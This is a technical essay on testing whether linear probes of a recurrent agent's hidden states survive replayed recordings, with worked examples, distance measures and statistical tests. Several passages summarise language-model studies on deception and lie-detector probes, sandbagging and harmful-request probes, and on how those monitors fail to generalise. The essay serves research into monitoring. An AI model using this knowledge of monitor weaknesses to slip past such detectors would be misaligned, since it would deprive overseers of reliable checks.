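The 50-step T-Maze has 51 positions before the final turn and two cues, so it has 102 states. An optimal agent visits them equally often, and its history determines which one it is in, so the information can't exceed log₂(102) = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. Information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 across all the networks, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In a 100-step maze, the best agents reached about 7.0 bits out of a maximum of 7.66. When the researchers added irrelevant variables to the 50-step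 maze, information about those variables fell during training.

Of the 6.67 bits, position accounts for log₂(51) = 5.67 and the cue for one, so an agent that had forgotten the cue could still score 5.67. If the estimate of 6.5 is accurate, the hidden state held at least 0.83 bits about the cue once position was known. In the longer maze, the same subtraction gives a lower bound of only about 0.34 bits. A network could also reach the full 6.67 bits by remembering the cue and counting its steps.

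Lambrechts and colleagues then tested one kind of network, the gated recurrent unit, under increasingly random behaviour. At each step, the agent took an exploratory action with probability ε and its preferred action otherwise. They raised ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and estimated the information at each value. At ε = 1, the agent's preferences had no effect on its behaviour. The researchers ran this condition in a live environment, but it is equivalent to replaying a random walker's log, because self-replay from the first step reproduces the hidden states. In the T-Maze, this walker still favoured one direction, moving right half the time and in each of the other three directions a sixth of the time.

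Information rose with training at every value of ε, including 1, but it was lower when behaviour was noisier. The researchers plotted these results without giving exact values, and concluded that the encoding generalised "reasonably well".

The fall might not mean that the encoding got worse. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the belief, which measures how varied the beliefs are, so behaviour that visits fewer states lowers the ceiling. In the T-Maze, though, this effect is tiny. Let n be the average number of steps that the random walker spends in each cell. On average, it crosses from each cell to the next n/2 times and crosses back n/6 times. It must cross forward once more than it crosses back, so n/2 − n/6 = 1 and n = 3. At the junction it has a one-in-three chance per step of turning and ending the episode, which also gives an average of 3 steps. All 102 states therefore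 remain equally common, and the ceiling stays at 6.67 bits. The same is true at every other value of ε once the agent has learned the maze. The 150-step limit on episodes cuts some slow walks short, but a rough calculation suggests that this lowers the ceiling by only about 0.02 bits at ε = 1.

Part of the fall may instead come from an inflated score at ε = 0. An agent that always walks straight has only 102 different histories, and a network scores perfectly if it gives each one a different hidden state, which it can do by counting steps. A random walker can reach the same cell by a vast number of routes, so the network has to track its position. The estimate may also fall further below the true value when the hidden states are more varied. To distinguish these effects from a weaker encoding of the cue, a researcher would have to decode the cue and the position separately, using moments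 matched on step number.

The entropy of the belief could matter more in the other environment they tested, Mountain Hike, where an agent climbs towards a summit using noisy readings of its altitude. An agent moving at random visits different terrain from a trained one, so its beliefs may be more or less varied. A change in information there could come from the terrain visited as well as from the agent's memory.

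These agents had also seen unusual histories during training, because they explored with ε = 0.2. Lambrechts and colleagues think this exploration helped the encoding survive random behaviour. They suggest Q-learning helped too, since estimating the value of every action generally takes more information than choosing the best one. An agent trained only on nearly perfect runs might lose more of its encoding when a researcher feeds it a log of erratic behaviour.

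## Does a probe trained in one condition work in the other?

Training a separate probe on each recording shows whether a feature is readable in both. The agent might still encode it differently in each, so the researcher also tests each probe on the other recording. The four scores form a transfer matrix, a two-by-two table with training conditions as rows and test conditions as columns.

All four scores should use the same network layer and the same amounts of training and test data. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* describes how to do this with human brain recordings. The researchers applied weights fitted in one condition to test data from the other, using the same 12-fold split for every score. The transfer scores didn't strictly need the split, because the two conditions shared no data. The split is essential for replayed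 fragments of an agent's own runs, because the same episodes appear in both recordings.

### Reading the matrix

Each row below is a transfer matrix for the T-Maze cue, with the training condition before the arrow and the test condition after it. The accuracies are invented for a case with normally distributed noise and enough data to find the best linear probe.

| What replay did to the cue | On-policy → on-policy | On-policy → replay | Replay → on-policy | Replay → replay |
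|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Moved it to a different unit | 93% | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| Erased it | 93% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Made it ten times fainter | 93% | 56% | 93% | 56% |
| Erased one of two copies | 99% | 82% | 93% | 93% |

If all four scores are high, replay has not lost the encoding, at least as far as a linear probe can detect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used this reasoning for language models fine-tuned to carry one of five hidden concepts. It trained probes under 16 combinations of fine-tuning and prompting conditions, tested each probe under all the other combinations, and concluded that the encoding carried over across many of them. But high scores don't rule out a shortcut that exists in both recordings. For example, a position probe that relies on elapsed time will transfer perfectly between two recordings of agents that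 walk straight.

If each probe works in its own condition but neither works in the other, the agent has a readable encoding in both. Probably either the encoding changed coordinates between conditions or only the threshold between the two answers moved. But the probes may also be detecting different information, such as the step number on-policy and an actual estimate of position in a replayed log of a wandering human.

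If the on-policy score is high and both scores on the replayed recording are low, the encoding may have failed to form. The T-Maze fragment that lost the cue should produce this pattern. The pattern can also occur when the encoding did form, if a change of coordinates makes the on-policy probe fail and there are too few replayed episodes to train the replay probe. The researcher can check whether the replay probe is still improving as she adds episodes, and try a more flexible probe in case the new code isn't linear.

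The remaining score, from testing the replay-trained probe on on-policy data, can reveal a faint trace of the cue in the replayed activations. In the fourth row, the gap between the Up and Down activations is 3 standard deviations of the noise on-policy but only 0.3 on replay, so no linear probe can exceed 56% on the replayed recording. But a probe that learned the right direction from those faint differences scores 93% on-policy. If the cue were gone from the replayed activations, the probe would score about 50%.

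In that row, the on-policy probe does as well on the replayed recording as any linear probe could, even though transfer appears to work in only one direction. A transfer score should therefore be compared with the score of a probe trained in the test condition. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* shows why this comparison matters in animals. The researchers trained classifiers on one rat's neural activity and tested them on another's. Sessions that were easy to classify also generalised better, and the best-performing rats had the most recorded units and the clearest signals.

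Transfer really is one-way in the last row. On-policy, unit A separates the two cues by 4 standard deviations and unit B by 3, so the best probe weights them 4 to 3 and gives a separation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. Under replay, unit A stops responding to the cue. The on-policy probe still gives unit A the larger weight, but unit A now adds only noise, so the separation falls to (4 × 0 + 3 × 3)/5 = 1.8. The replay-trained probe ignores unit A and works equally well in both recordings. One-way transfer suggests that the on-policy probe relied on something that replay removed, while another copy of the information remained. What replay removed could be a second encoding of the cue or a shortcut that existed only on-policy.

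One-way transfer also occurs in real networks. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes to detect lies that language models told under instruction. The scores below are AUROCs. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. In a model with 4 billion parameters, one probe was trained on roleplay and another on simple factual questions, and each scored at least 0.98 on the kind of lie it was trained on. The roleplay probe scored 0.874 on the factual questions, but the factual probe scored only 0.512 on roleplay.

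The choice of layer was not the main reason the probes failed to transfer. Kumar had taken each probe from the layer that worked best on its training data. In two larger models, retraining the probes at the best layer for the test data made the average transfer score slightly worse, by 0.048 and 0.028.

### A lost threshold

A probe can fail on a replayed recording even when the encoding is as clear as before and lies along the same direction. The following example is worked out from invented numbers.

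Suppose the on-policy probe's scores for the Up and Down cues form two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are 1.5 and −1.5, three standard deviations apart, and the probe answers "Up" above zero. Its accuracy is

Φ(1.5) = 93.3%

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Replaying a human player's log then adds 1.5 to every score. The means become 3 and 0. The probe now gets 99.9% of the Up moments right but only 50% of the Down moments, because half of them lie above the old threshold. Overall accuracy falls to 74.9%. A new probe fitted to the replayed recording moves the threshold to 1.5 and gets 93.3% again. If that probe is then tested on-policy, the same error occurs in reverse, so the transfer matrix is

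| | Tested on-policy | Tested on replay |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on-policy** | 93.3% | 74.9% |
| **Trained on replay** | 74.9% | 93.3% |

The AUROC doesn't change, since adding the same amount to every score leaves their order intact. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the formula for two equal normal distributions whose means are d′ standard deviations apart:

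AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983 in all four cells. The probe's threshold no longer fits the replayed activations, but the encoding is intact. If the shift were 3 instead of 1.5, the old probe's accuracy would be 53.3%, close to chance, while its AUROC would still be 0.983. A researcher who reported only accuracy would probably conclude that the cue was no longer encoded. Another sign of a misplaced threshold is that nearly all the errors fall on one cue.

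A rotation does affect the ranking. If the direction between the two classes turns by an angle θ and the activations in each class spread equally in all directions, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. At 60 degrees, d′ falls from 3 to 1.5. With the threshold still midway between the classes, accuracy is 77%, close to the 75% in the shift example, but the AUROC drops to 0.86.

An uneven shift can be mistaken for this. If half the replayed moments shift by 3 and the other half don't shift, the AUROC is 0.87 over all moments but 0.98 within each half. A researcher who suspects that the shift depends on the step number or the last action should calculate the AUROC separately for each value of that variable.

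A rotation may weaken a probe less than the cosine suggests. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base language models and applied them unchanged to versions that developers had trained further. The direction between safe and unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. For the models trained on another model's reasoning, the cosine rule predicted that the old probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but it kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions the probe ignored. The models differed in their weights rather than their inputs, but the results suggest that measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe.

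Tsatsos also found that a threshold catching 90% of unsafe requests in the main test set caught only 19% to 34% in another. The base models' AUROC fell too, from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, so changing the threshold would have solved only part of the problem.

### Repairing the old probe

To find out what changed, the researcher can repair the on-policy probe in stages, using more free parameters each time. She should fit each repair on some replayed episodes and test it on others.

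The smallest repair is to refit only the intercept, b in w·h + b, which moves the threshold without changing the weights. If this restores the on-policy accuracy, the old direction still separates the cues. Fitting a single number carries little risk of overfitting. In the T-Maze she may not need labels, because the two cues are equally common and she can set the threshold at the average replayed score, which is 1.5 in the example.

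A new intercept can't fix scores that are in the wrong order. In Kumar's largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the scores still contain information, but their order is reversed. The researcher could flip the sign, but she would need labels from the new condition to know that the order was reversed.

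If the intercept isn't enough, she can try a linear realignment: a map that converts each replayed hidden state h′ into an estimate of the on-policy one, Ah′ + c. She then applies the old probe to the result. Success is supposed to show that the code is the same apart from its coordinates, but it depends on how she fitted the map. Applying the old probe after the map gives

w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

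This is just another linear probe on the replayed activations, with weights Aᵀw. If she chooses A to fit the labels, she can turn w into any weights she likes. Even if the old probe were a random direction, the realigned version would do as well as a newly trained one. Restricting A to rotations doesn't prevent this, because a rotation can point w in any direction. A map fitted with labels can therefore make two unrelated codes appear to match.

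Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, observed a similar problem in image classifiers. They connected layers of a network with linear maps plus an offset, and measured how well the combined network classified images. As a basic check, each layer should have matched itself better than any other layer. Maps trained on image labels passed this check only 64% of the time in one type of network and 24% in another, while maps fitted to reproduce the activations directly passed every time. The label-trained maps had often produced activations that were unlike the receiving layer's normal inputs but still led to the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity add that a failure is informative even when the maps are trained on labels. For a linear probe, a failure means no linear readout works.

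Flexible maps are worse, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any neural network. In the paper's experiments, such maps worked almost perfectly even on networks with random weights. They also worked on unseen data, so testing on separate episodes doesn't rule out a spurious match. For example, if the replayed hidden state contains the agent's coordinates, a flexible map could compute the distance to the goal even if the agent never did. But no map can restore information that is entirely absent, so every repair fails on the T-Maze fragment that lost the cue.

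Fitting the map without labels requires pairs of hidden states from the same moment in both recordings. Replayed fragments of the agent's own runs provide these pairs, but a human player's log does not, because the agent did not play those games. An unrestricted least-squares map is a weaker test than it looks. It predicts each unit separately, so applying the old probe to its output is the same as training a new linear probe to predict the old probe's on-policy scores. A rotation fitted to the pairs is a stricter test. It must align all the activations at once while preserving the distances between them, so success is good evidence that the encoding was rotated rather than lost.

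The last repair is to retrain the whole probe on replayed data, which gives the replay → replay score again. If only this works, the cue is linearly readable under replay, but the researcher has no evidence that its code resembles the on-policy one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) gives an example where retraining worked after the previous repair failed. It moved probes from a small language model to a larger one through a fitted map. Most of the probes worked reasonably well, but those for data sets about code and language did so only after being retrained on the same features.

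### How probes fail in language models

Language-model studies provide much of the evidence on why a probe's direction stops working. For their ICML workshop paper *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive roleplay and tested it on two data sets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The probe's AUROCs were 0.706 and 0.874 on insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new data sets reached between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe used the wrong direction.

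Yoo and Skapars then expressed the activations in terms of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They retrained the probe on roleplay using only a few of the top 100 components. Using 8 to 15 well-chosen components raised the AUROC by 0.22 on one insider-trading set and 0.23 on sandbagging, which nearly closed the gap. The components the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. They seemed to capture surface features of the roleplay data, while those that transferred captured the contrast more abstractly.

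However, choosing the best components required labels from the new data sets, so this result shows that a shared set of directions exists but not how to find it in advance. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of what they encoded, without those labels, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading set but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. In a replay study, using replayed labels to choose components would have the same weakness as using them to fit a realignment.

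More varied training data can also help. Kumar's probes failed when the models wrote in unfamiliar styles, and those for the largest model fell to chance. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, probes for two of the models averaged AUROCs of about 0.98 on four other styles. A researcher could train one probe on both on-policy and replayed episodes, but its success wouldn't prove that the agent encodes the cue the same way in both. If one unit carries the cue on-policy and another carries it under replay, a probe that adds the two units' activations will work in both conditions.

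A detector can transfer poorly even when the model produced all the data itself. Earlier lie detectors had generalised poorly, possibly because researchers had trained them on lies that the models hadn't chosen to tell. To test this, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, set up 12 situations in which language models lied of their own accord. They then trained models on half the types of lie to answer whether they had lied. Unlike training a linear probe, this fine-tuning changed the network itself. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and further training didn't close the gap.

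On-policy data didn't ensure transfer between types of lie. Transfer depended on surface similarity. A detector trained on false denials of one ability worked on deliberately bad chess moves, which also involved pretending to be unable to do something, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. Some of the failure may be due to the labels, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them. The different types of lie may also share no single encoding.

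A low score on replay from a probe trained on-policy therefore doesn't show that replay caused the drop. The researcher also needs a control in which the agent's situation changes but the recording remains on-policy. Suppose a cue probe scores 93% in the ordinary T-Maze and 74% on a replayed log of a random walker. If it also scores 75% when the agent acts for itself in the stochastic T-Maze, the probe may be too specialised. If it scores 92% there, replay or the walker's unusual behaviour is a better explanation.

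### The missing measurement in agents

Nobody appears to have published a full transfer matrix for on-policy and replayed recordings of a reinforcement-learning agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports only the score for probes both trained and tested on on-policy recordings. The researchers collected new data for each stage of the agent's training because the concepts depended on its behaviour. The aircraft study came closer to a full matrix because it used both reference and refitted probes, but it didn't involve replay.

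The random-behaviour experiment by Lambrechts and colleagues doesn't show whether a probe trained in one condition works in the other. It measured mutual information, which doesn't depend on coordinates, so a network could encode the cue in completely different units at each level of randomness and get the same score. But the hidden states from such an experiment would be enough to build the matrix. A researcher could train one cue probe on episodes without exploration and another on fully random episodes, then test both on new episodes of each kind. The random episodes would stand in for a replayed log of a random walker.

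## How far has the distribution of hidden states moved?

When a probe stops working on a replayed recording, a researcher can compare the hidden states to see what changed. Most of these comparisons need no labels, so they are possible even with too few labelled episodes to train a second probe.

If she replayed fragments of the agent's own runs, each replayed state h'_t has a matching on-policy state h_t from the same moment, and she can subtract one from the other as in the self-replay check. If she replayed a human player's log, there are no matching states, so she can only compare the full set of replayed states with the full set of on-policy ones.

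If every paired difference is zero, the two distributions are identical, but identical distributions don't imply that the paired differences are zero. Suppose one unit is at +1 after an Up cue and −1 after a Down cue, and replay reverses this. Every state moves by 2, but if the cues are equally common, the unit is at each value half the time in both recordings, so any distance between the distributions is zero. The researcher should therefore look at paired differences whenever she can match states between the recordings.

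### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is the difference between the average states, μ' − μ, where μ is the on-policy mean and μ' the replayed one. Its length depends on the units' scales, however. A shift of 1 is trivial in a unit that normally varies by 10 and enormous in one that varies by 0.1. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D² = (μ' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ' − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the on-policy states, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. If the units are independent, D² is the sum of the squared shifts, each measured in that unit's own standard deviations. In the example, the two shifts contribute 0.01 and 100.

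Replacing μ' with a single state h' gives that state's distance from the on-policy average, which helps to find the moments when the hidden state moved most. For on-policy states, the squared distance averages roughly the number of units.

The researcher estimates μ and Σ from half of the on-policy episodes, then calculates D for the replayed episodes and the remaining on-policy ones. With hundreds of units and a few dozen episodes, the estimate of Σ will be poor or impossible to invert. Adding a small constant to its diagonal stabilizes the calculation. Keeping only the directions of largest variance also works, but it may discard the cue.

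The spread can change while the mean stays put. Along any direction u, the ratio of variances is

r(u) = (uᵀ Σ' u) / (uᵀ Σ u)

where Σ' is the covariance of the replayed states. A ratio of 1 means no change. For a single overall figure, she can divide the size of Σ' − Σ by the size of Σ, taking the size of a matrix to be the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Mean and covariance together still miss some changes. Suppose a unit is at +1 or −1 on-policy, depending on the cue, but under replay takes normally distributed values with mean 0 and variance 1 that are unrelated to the cue. The encoding is gone, but the mean and variance are unchanged.

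The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect this. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two samples' averages that any function from a chosen class of smooth functions can produce. In practice, the researcher calculates it from a kernel, a measure of how similar two states are. The usual Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

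She averages k over pairs of on-policy states, over pairs of replayed states, and over pairs with one state from each recording, leaving out comparisons of a state with itself. Then

MMD² = (on-policy average) + (replayed average) − 2 × (mixed average)

Gretton and colleagues explain that, with this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. But the bandwidth σ determines how easily we can detect a difference from a finite sample. For the unit that lost its two values, MMD² is 0.23 with σ = 0.5, 0.04 with σ = 1, and about two millionths with σ = 5.

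σ is often set to the median distance between states, although *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) describes choosing σ to maximise the test's power as more principled. The median can be a bad choice for a large network. If 100 independent units each have a variance of 1, two states are typically about 14 apart, and with σ = 14 a change in the distribution of one unit will be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

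### Training a classifier to tell the recordings apart

The researcher can also train a classifier to guess which recording a hidden state came from. (Unlike the classifier used earlier to match recordings, this one reads the hidden states.) If the distributions are the same, it should be right about half the time on new data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure for independent examples. Adapted to episodes, it is:

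1. Label every on-policy state 0 and every replayed state 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Assign whole episodes to a training set or a test set. Both halves of a pair go to the same set.
3. Train the classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what chance would produce.

An accuracy of 70% is easier to interpret than an MMD of 0.04. The classifier's most confident predictions show which moments changed, and the weights of a linear classifier show which units changed. However, standard linear methods such as logistic regression can't detect a difference when the two recordings have the same average, so they would miss the unit that lost its two values. A more flexible classifier can detect that change, but it needs more training data.

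For recurrent networks, the idea goes back to a training method. Networks that generate text or sound usually learn by teacher forcing, in which they receive the correct previous item at every step instead of their own output. When they later generate freely, they receive their own outputs, including any mistakes. Teacher forcing and free generation thus resemble replayed and on-policy recordings, respectively.

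Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two modes apart. It read the hidden states of a whole sequence, and optionally the output probabilities, with one forward and one backward recurrent network, then estimated the probability that the inputs had come from the training data. They trained the generating network to fool the discriminator, so that the generating network's hidden states would behave alike in both modes. They used the discriminator's feedback only when its accuracy was above 75%, and stopped training it whenever its accuracy passed 99%.

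They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE. After teacher forcing, the two modes occupied separate regions by step 500. After Professor Forcing, the regions largely overlapped. The average distance between their centres, over 30 plots for each method, was 3,000 after teacher forcing and 1,800 after Professor Forcing. Distances in t-SNE plots are a poor guide to distances between the original states, so the separation is more informative than the numbers. Professor Forcing made no difference to speech synthesis when the training sequences were shorter than 100 steps.

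Lamb and colleagues measured this in artificial networks that generated sequences rather than acting in an environment, and they didn't test whether a probe survived the shift. For diagnosis, the researcher needs only the discriminator and doesn't change the agent's weights. Dou, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Forcing for Sequence-to-Sequence Model Training*, count the need to design and train a discriminator as a disadvantage of Professor Forcing, but both are simpler when the agent's network isn't changing.

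A discriminator that reads whole sequences can detect changes that are invisible at any single step. In a hypothetical example, a unit is set to +1 or −1 at the start of each on-policy episode and stays there, preserving the cue. Under replay, it jumps at random between +1 and −1 at every step. At any one step, both values are equally common in both recordings, so a discriminator that reads single states is right half the time. A discriminator that reads ten steps in a row can answer "on-policy" if the unit never changes and "replay" otherwise. A random sequence stays constant for ten steps only once in 512 cases, so this discriminator is right 99.9% of the time.

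A sequence classifier may also succeed for a trivial reason, such as a human player turning back in the corridor when the agent never does. It needs more episodes too, since each one supplies only a few separate sequences. A less demanding compromise is to give an ordinary classifier the states from two neighbouring steps.

### How much difference is normal?

Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the researcher needs to know how large a distance to expect without any shift. She can split the on-policy episodes at random into two groups, calculate the distance between them, and repeat this many times. The groups should be the same size as those in the real comparison, because smaller samples differ more.

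The split has to keep episodes whole. Suppose she has 20 on-policy and 20 replayed episodes of 100 steps each, or 4,000 states in total. She compares the average value of one unit between the two recordings. The unit's values have a variance of 1 in each recording, half from a component that stays constant throughout an episode, such as a trace of the cue, and half from independent noise at each step.

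If all 4,000 states were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

√(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) = 0.032

But averaging 100 steps removes only the noise that varies from step to step. An episode's average still has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505, and each recording has only 20 such averages, so the real standard error is

√(0.505/20 + 0.505/20) = 0.225

The 4,000 states carry about as much evidence as 79 independent ones, so the standard error is seven times as large as it would be if they were all independent. A test that assumes independence and is set to a 5% false-positive rate would detect a shift in about 78% of experiments where none exists.

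Treating states from the same episode as independent is a mistake for the classifier, as it is for a cue probe. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that, with n independent test examples and no real difference, accuracy has a standard error of √(1/(4n)). This is 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 states but 11 points for 20 whole episodes, so an accuracy of 55% could look like strong evidence of a difference when it is well within chance. Randomly splitting individual states between the training and test sets is even worse, because a classifier that recognises episodes may score far above 50% even when both sets of episodes being compared are on-policy.

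A permutation test avoids these problems. The researcher pools the 40 episodes, randomly relabels 20 of them as on-policy and 20 as replayed, and recalculates the distance, retraining the classifier if she uses one. After 999 relabellings, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of relabelled distances at least as large as the real one) / 1,000

If the recordings contain the same episodes, she should instead swap the two labels at random within each pair of matching episodes. Permuting whole episodes also corrects for a bias in MMD. About 5% of the pairs of hidden states within each recording here come from the same episode and are unusually similar, which raises MMD even when the distribution hasn't shifted, but the relabelled data have the same excess.

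Permuting single time steps would destroy this structure. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, explain that this produces too many false positives in a time series. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) confirmed this for a related test on simulated series of 1,000 points, where the false-positive rate rose far above the intended 5% as neighbouring points became more dependent. For a single long recording, Chwialkowski and colleagues offer an alternative that multiplies the terms of the test statistic by random series that are correlated over time. This method assumes that dependence fades as points get further apart. A T-Maze agent's memory of the cue shouldn't fade within an episode, so permuting whole episodes is safer.

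A significant shift may not be due to replay, since a human player's log takes the agent to unfamiliar places. The stochastic T-Maze can serve as an on-policy control, as it did for transfer scores. If on-policy recordings from the ordinary and stochastic mazes are as far apart as the distance measured for the human log, and the probe works in both mazes, the size of the shift alone can't explain why the probe failed on the log.

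### Which shifts affect the probe?

A linear probe responds only to movement along its weight vector w. The researcher can split the mean shift Δ = μ' − μ into two parts:

Δ_along = (w·Δ / ‖w‖²) w

Δ_rest = Δ − Δ_along

The second part is perpendicular to w, so it doesn't affect the average score. If a variable has several classes and the probe has a weight vector for each, Δ_along is the part of the shift that lies in the span of those vectors.

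If the average score moves, the probe may need only a corrected threshold, as in the earlier example of a lost threshold. To find out whether the cues have also moved closer together, the researcher needs labels for some replayed episodes so that she can calculate a separate shift for each cue. The threshold moves by half the sum of w·Δ_Up and w·Δ_Down, and the gap between the cues changes by their difference. She should also compare wᵀΣw for each cue before and after, because extra noise along w can make the cues harder to distinguish even if the gap is unchanged. For example, quadrupling the noise variance halves the separation measured in standard deviations.

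The overall size of a shift can be misleading. In another invented example, an agent has 100 independent units. Ninety-nine have a variance of 1 and carry no information about the cue. The last, the cue unit, has a mean of 0.15 after Up and −0.15 after Down, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, so a probe on it is right 93% of the time. One replayed recording adds 10 to an irrelevant unit, and another moves both of the cue unit's means to zero.

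| | 10 added to an irrelevant unit | Cue unit's two means merged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of each state, relative to its typical length | 100% | 1.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance between the mean states | 10 | 0 |
| Best possible classifier of single states | almost 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the on-policy cue probe | 93% | 50% |

Every distance measure in the table is larger for the harmless shift than for the destructive one. The change in the irrelevant unit lies entirely in Δ_rest. The overall Δ does not show that the means merged, because the Up and Down states moved in opposite directions, but w·Δ_Up and w·Δ_Down show the loss.

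Similarity indices have the same weakness. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a popular index for comparing two sets of activations recorded at the same moments. If the rows of X and Y are the paired states, with each unit's average subtracted, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the summed squares. It equals 1 if one set is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Large components dominate it, because each one counts in proportion to the square of its variance. In the example, CKA would be 0.999995 even if replay silenced the cue unit completely.

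The CKA distance between two sets of hidden states can stay small even when one has lost much of the information a probe needs. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They then measured how well a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of film reviews. They had to remove 97% of the components before the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between networks trained from different random starting weights. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance was 50%.

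Another index, orthogonal Procrustes distance, measures how closely a rotation can align the two sets. It exceeded its baseline when about 85% of the components were removed, at which point accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted CCA exceeded its baseline at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But it was so sensitive to the random starting weights that the same layer in two networks scored as less alike than very different layers in one network.

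*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that the opposite manipulation, removing only the largest component, lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273 in artificial data with a few dominant components. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise until it closely matched recordings from monkeys' brains. For one set of recordings, a decoder read the animal's task less accurately from the adjusted data than from the real recordings, even when CKA was near 1. None of these experiments involved replaying an agent, but CKA is calculated the same way for any activations. High CKA between on-policy and replayed states is therefore weak evidence that a low-variance encoding survived.

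### Why a small distance doesn't guarantee transfer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one distribution to another. For a yes-or-no probe p trained on-policy and tested on replay, it is

ε_replay(p) ≤ ε_on(p) + ½d + λ

Here ε_on(p) and ε_replay(p) are the error rates of probe p in the on-policy and replayed recordings. The distance d depends on which probes the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. Any two allowed probes disagree on some fraction of the on-policy states and some fraction of the replayed states. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of allowed probes, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_on(p) + ε_replay(p) that any single allowed probe can achieve.

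To see why the bound holds, call that best single probe p*. On replayed states, p can be wrong only where p* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on replayed states than on on-policy states, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these limits gives the bound.

A small d doesn't keep the bound low if λ is large. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case where the two distributions match perfectly but the labels are reversed. Any classifier that is right about a point in one is wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. The same is true of the unit that swapped its values for Up and Down. Its d is 0, and the on-policy probe makes no errors on-policy but gets every replayed cue wrong. This is consistent with the bound because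 λ = 1.

A probe can also fail on replay if the variable's frequencies differ between on-policy and replayed episodes. Suppose 50% of on-policy episodes and 90% of replayed ones have an Up cue, but the hidden states have the same distribution in both. A probe that is perfect on-policy predicts "Up" for half the on-policy episodes, so it must also predict "Up" for half the replayed ones, and it is wrong on at least 40% of them. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

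A large d doesn't imply failure either, because the bound is only an upper limit. Adding 10 to the irrelevant unit makes ½d almost 1, but the probe's accuracy doesn't change.

In principle, the researcher can estimate the distance from the error rate e of a classifier that tells the recordings apart. Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives a distance of 2(1 − 2e), which is 0.8 for a classifier with 70% accuracy. For linear classifiers, this estimate can understate d, because two linear probes can disagree over a region that no single linear classifier can separate from the rest.

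The finite-sample version of the bound adds a term for sampling error. With a linear probe on 512 units and 4,000 independent states from each recording, that term is about 6, whereas an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 29 million independent states. The bound helps explain why transfer can fail, but in a study of ordinary size it won't guarantee that a probe will work. Estimating λ also requires labels from both recordings, and a researcher who has those can test the probe directly.

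## Does the hidden-state difference fade, persist or grow?

Replay from a blank hidden state almost always gets the first few states wrong. The error does little harm if it is gone ten steps later, but it can ruin the recording if it lasts. A distance between two whole recordings averages over many moments, so it can't distinguish these cases. The researcher can tell them apart by running two copies of the agent side by side.

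### The two-copy test

She loads the same frozen weights into both copies and starts them from different hidden states. She then feeds both the same replayed inputs, including the same stored past actions, and ignores the actions the copies would have chosen. At each step, she records the distance between them:

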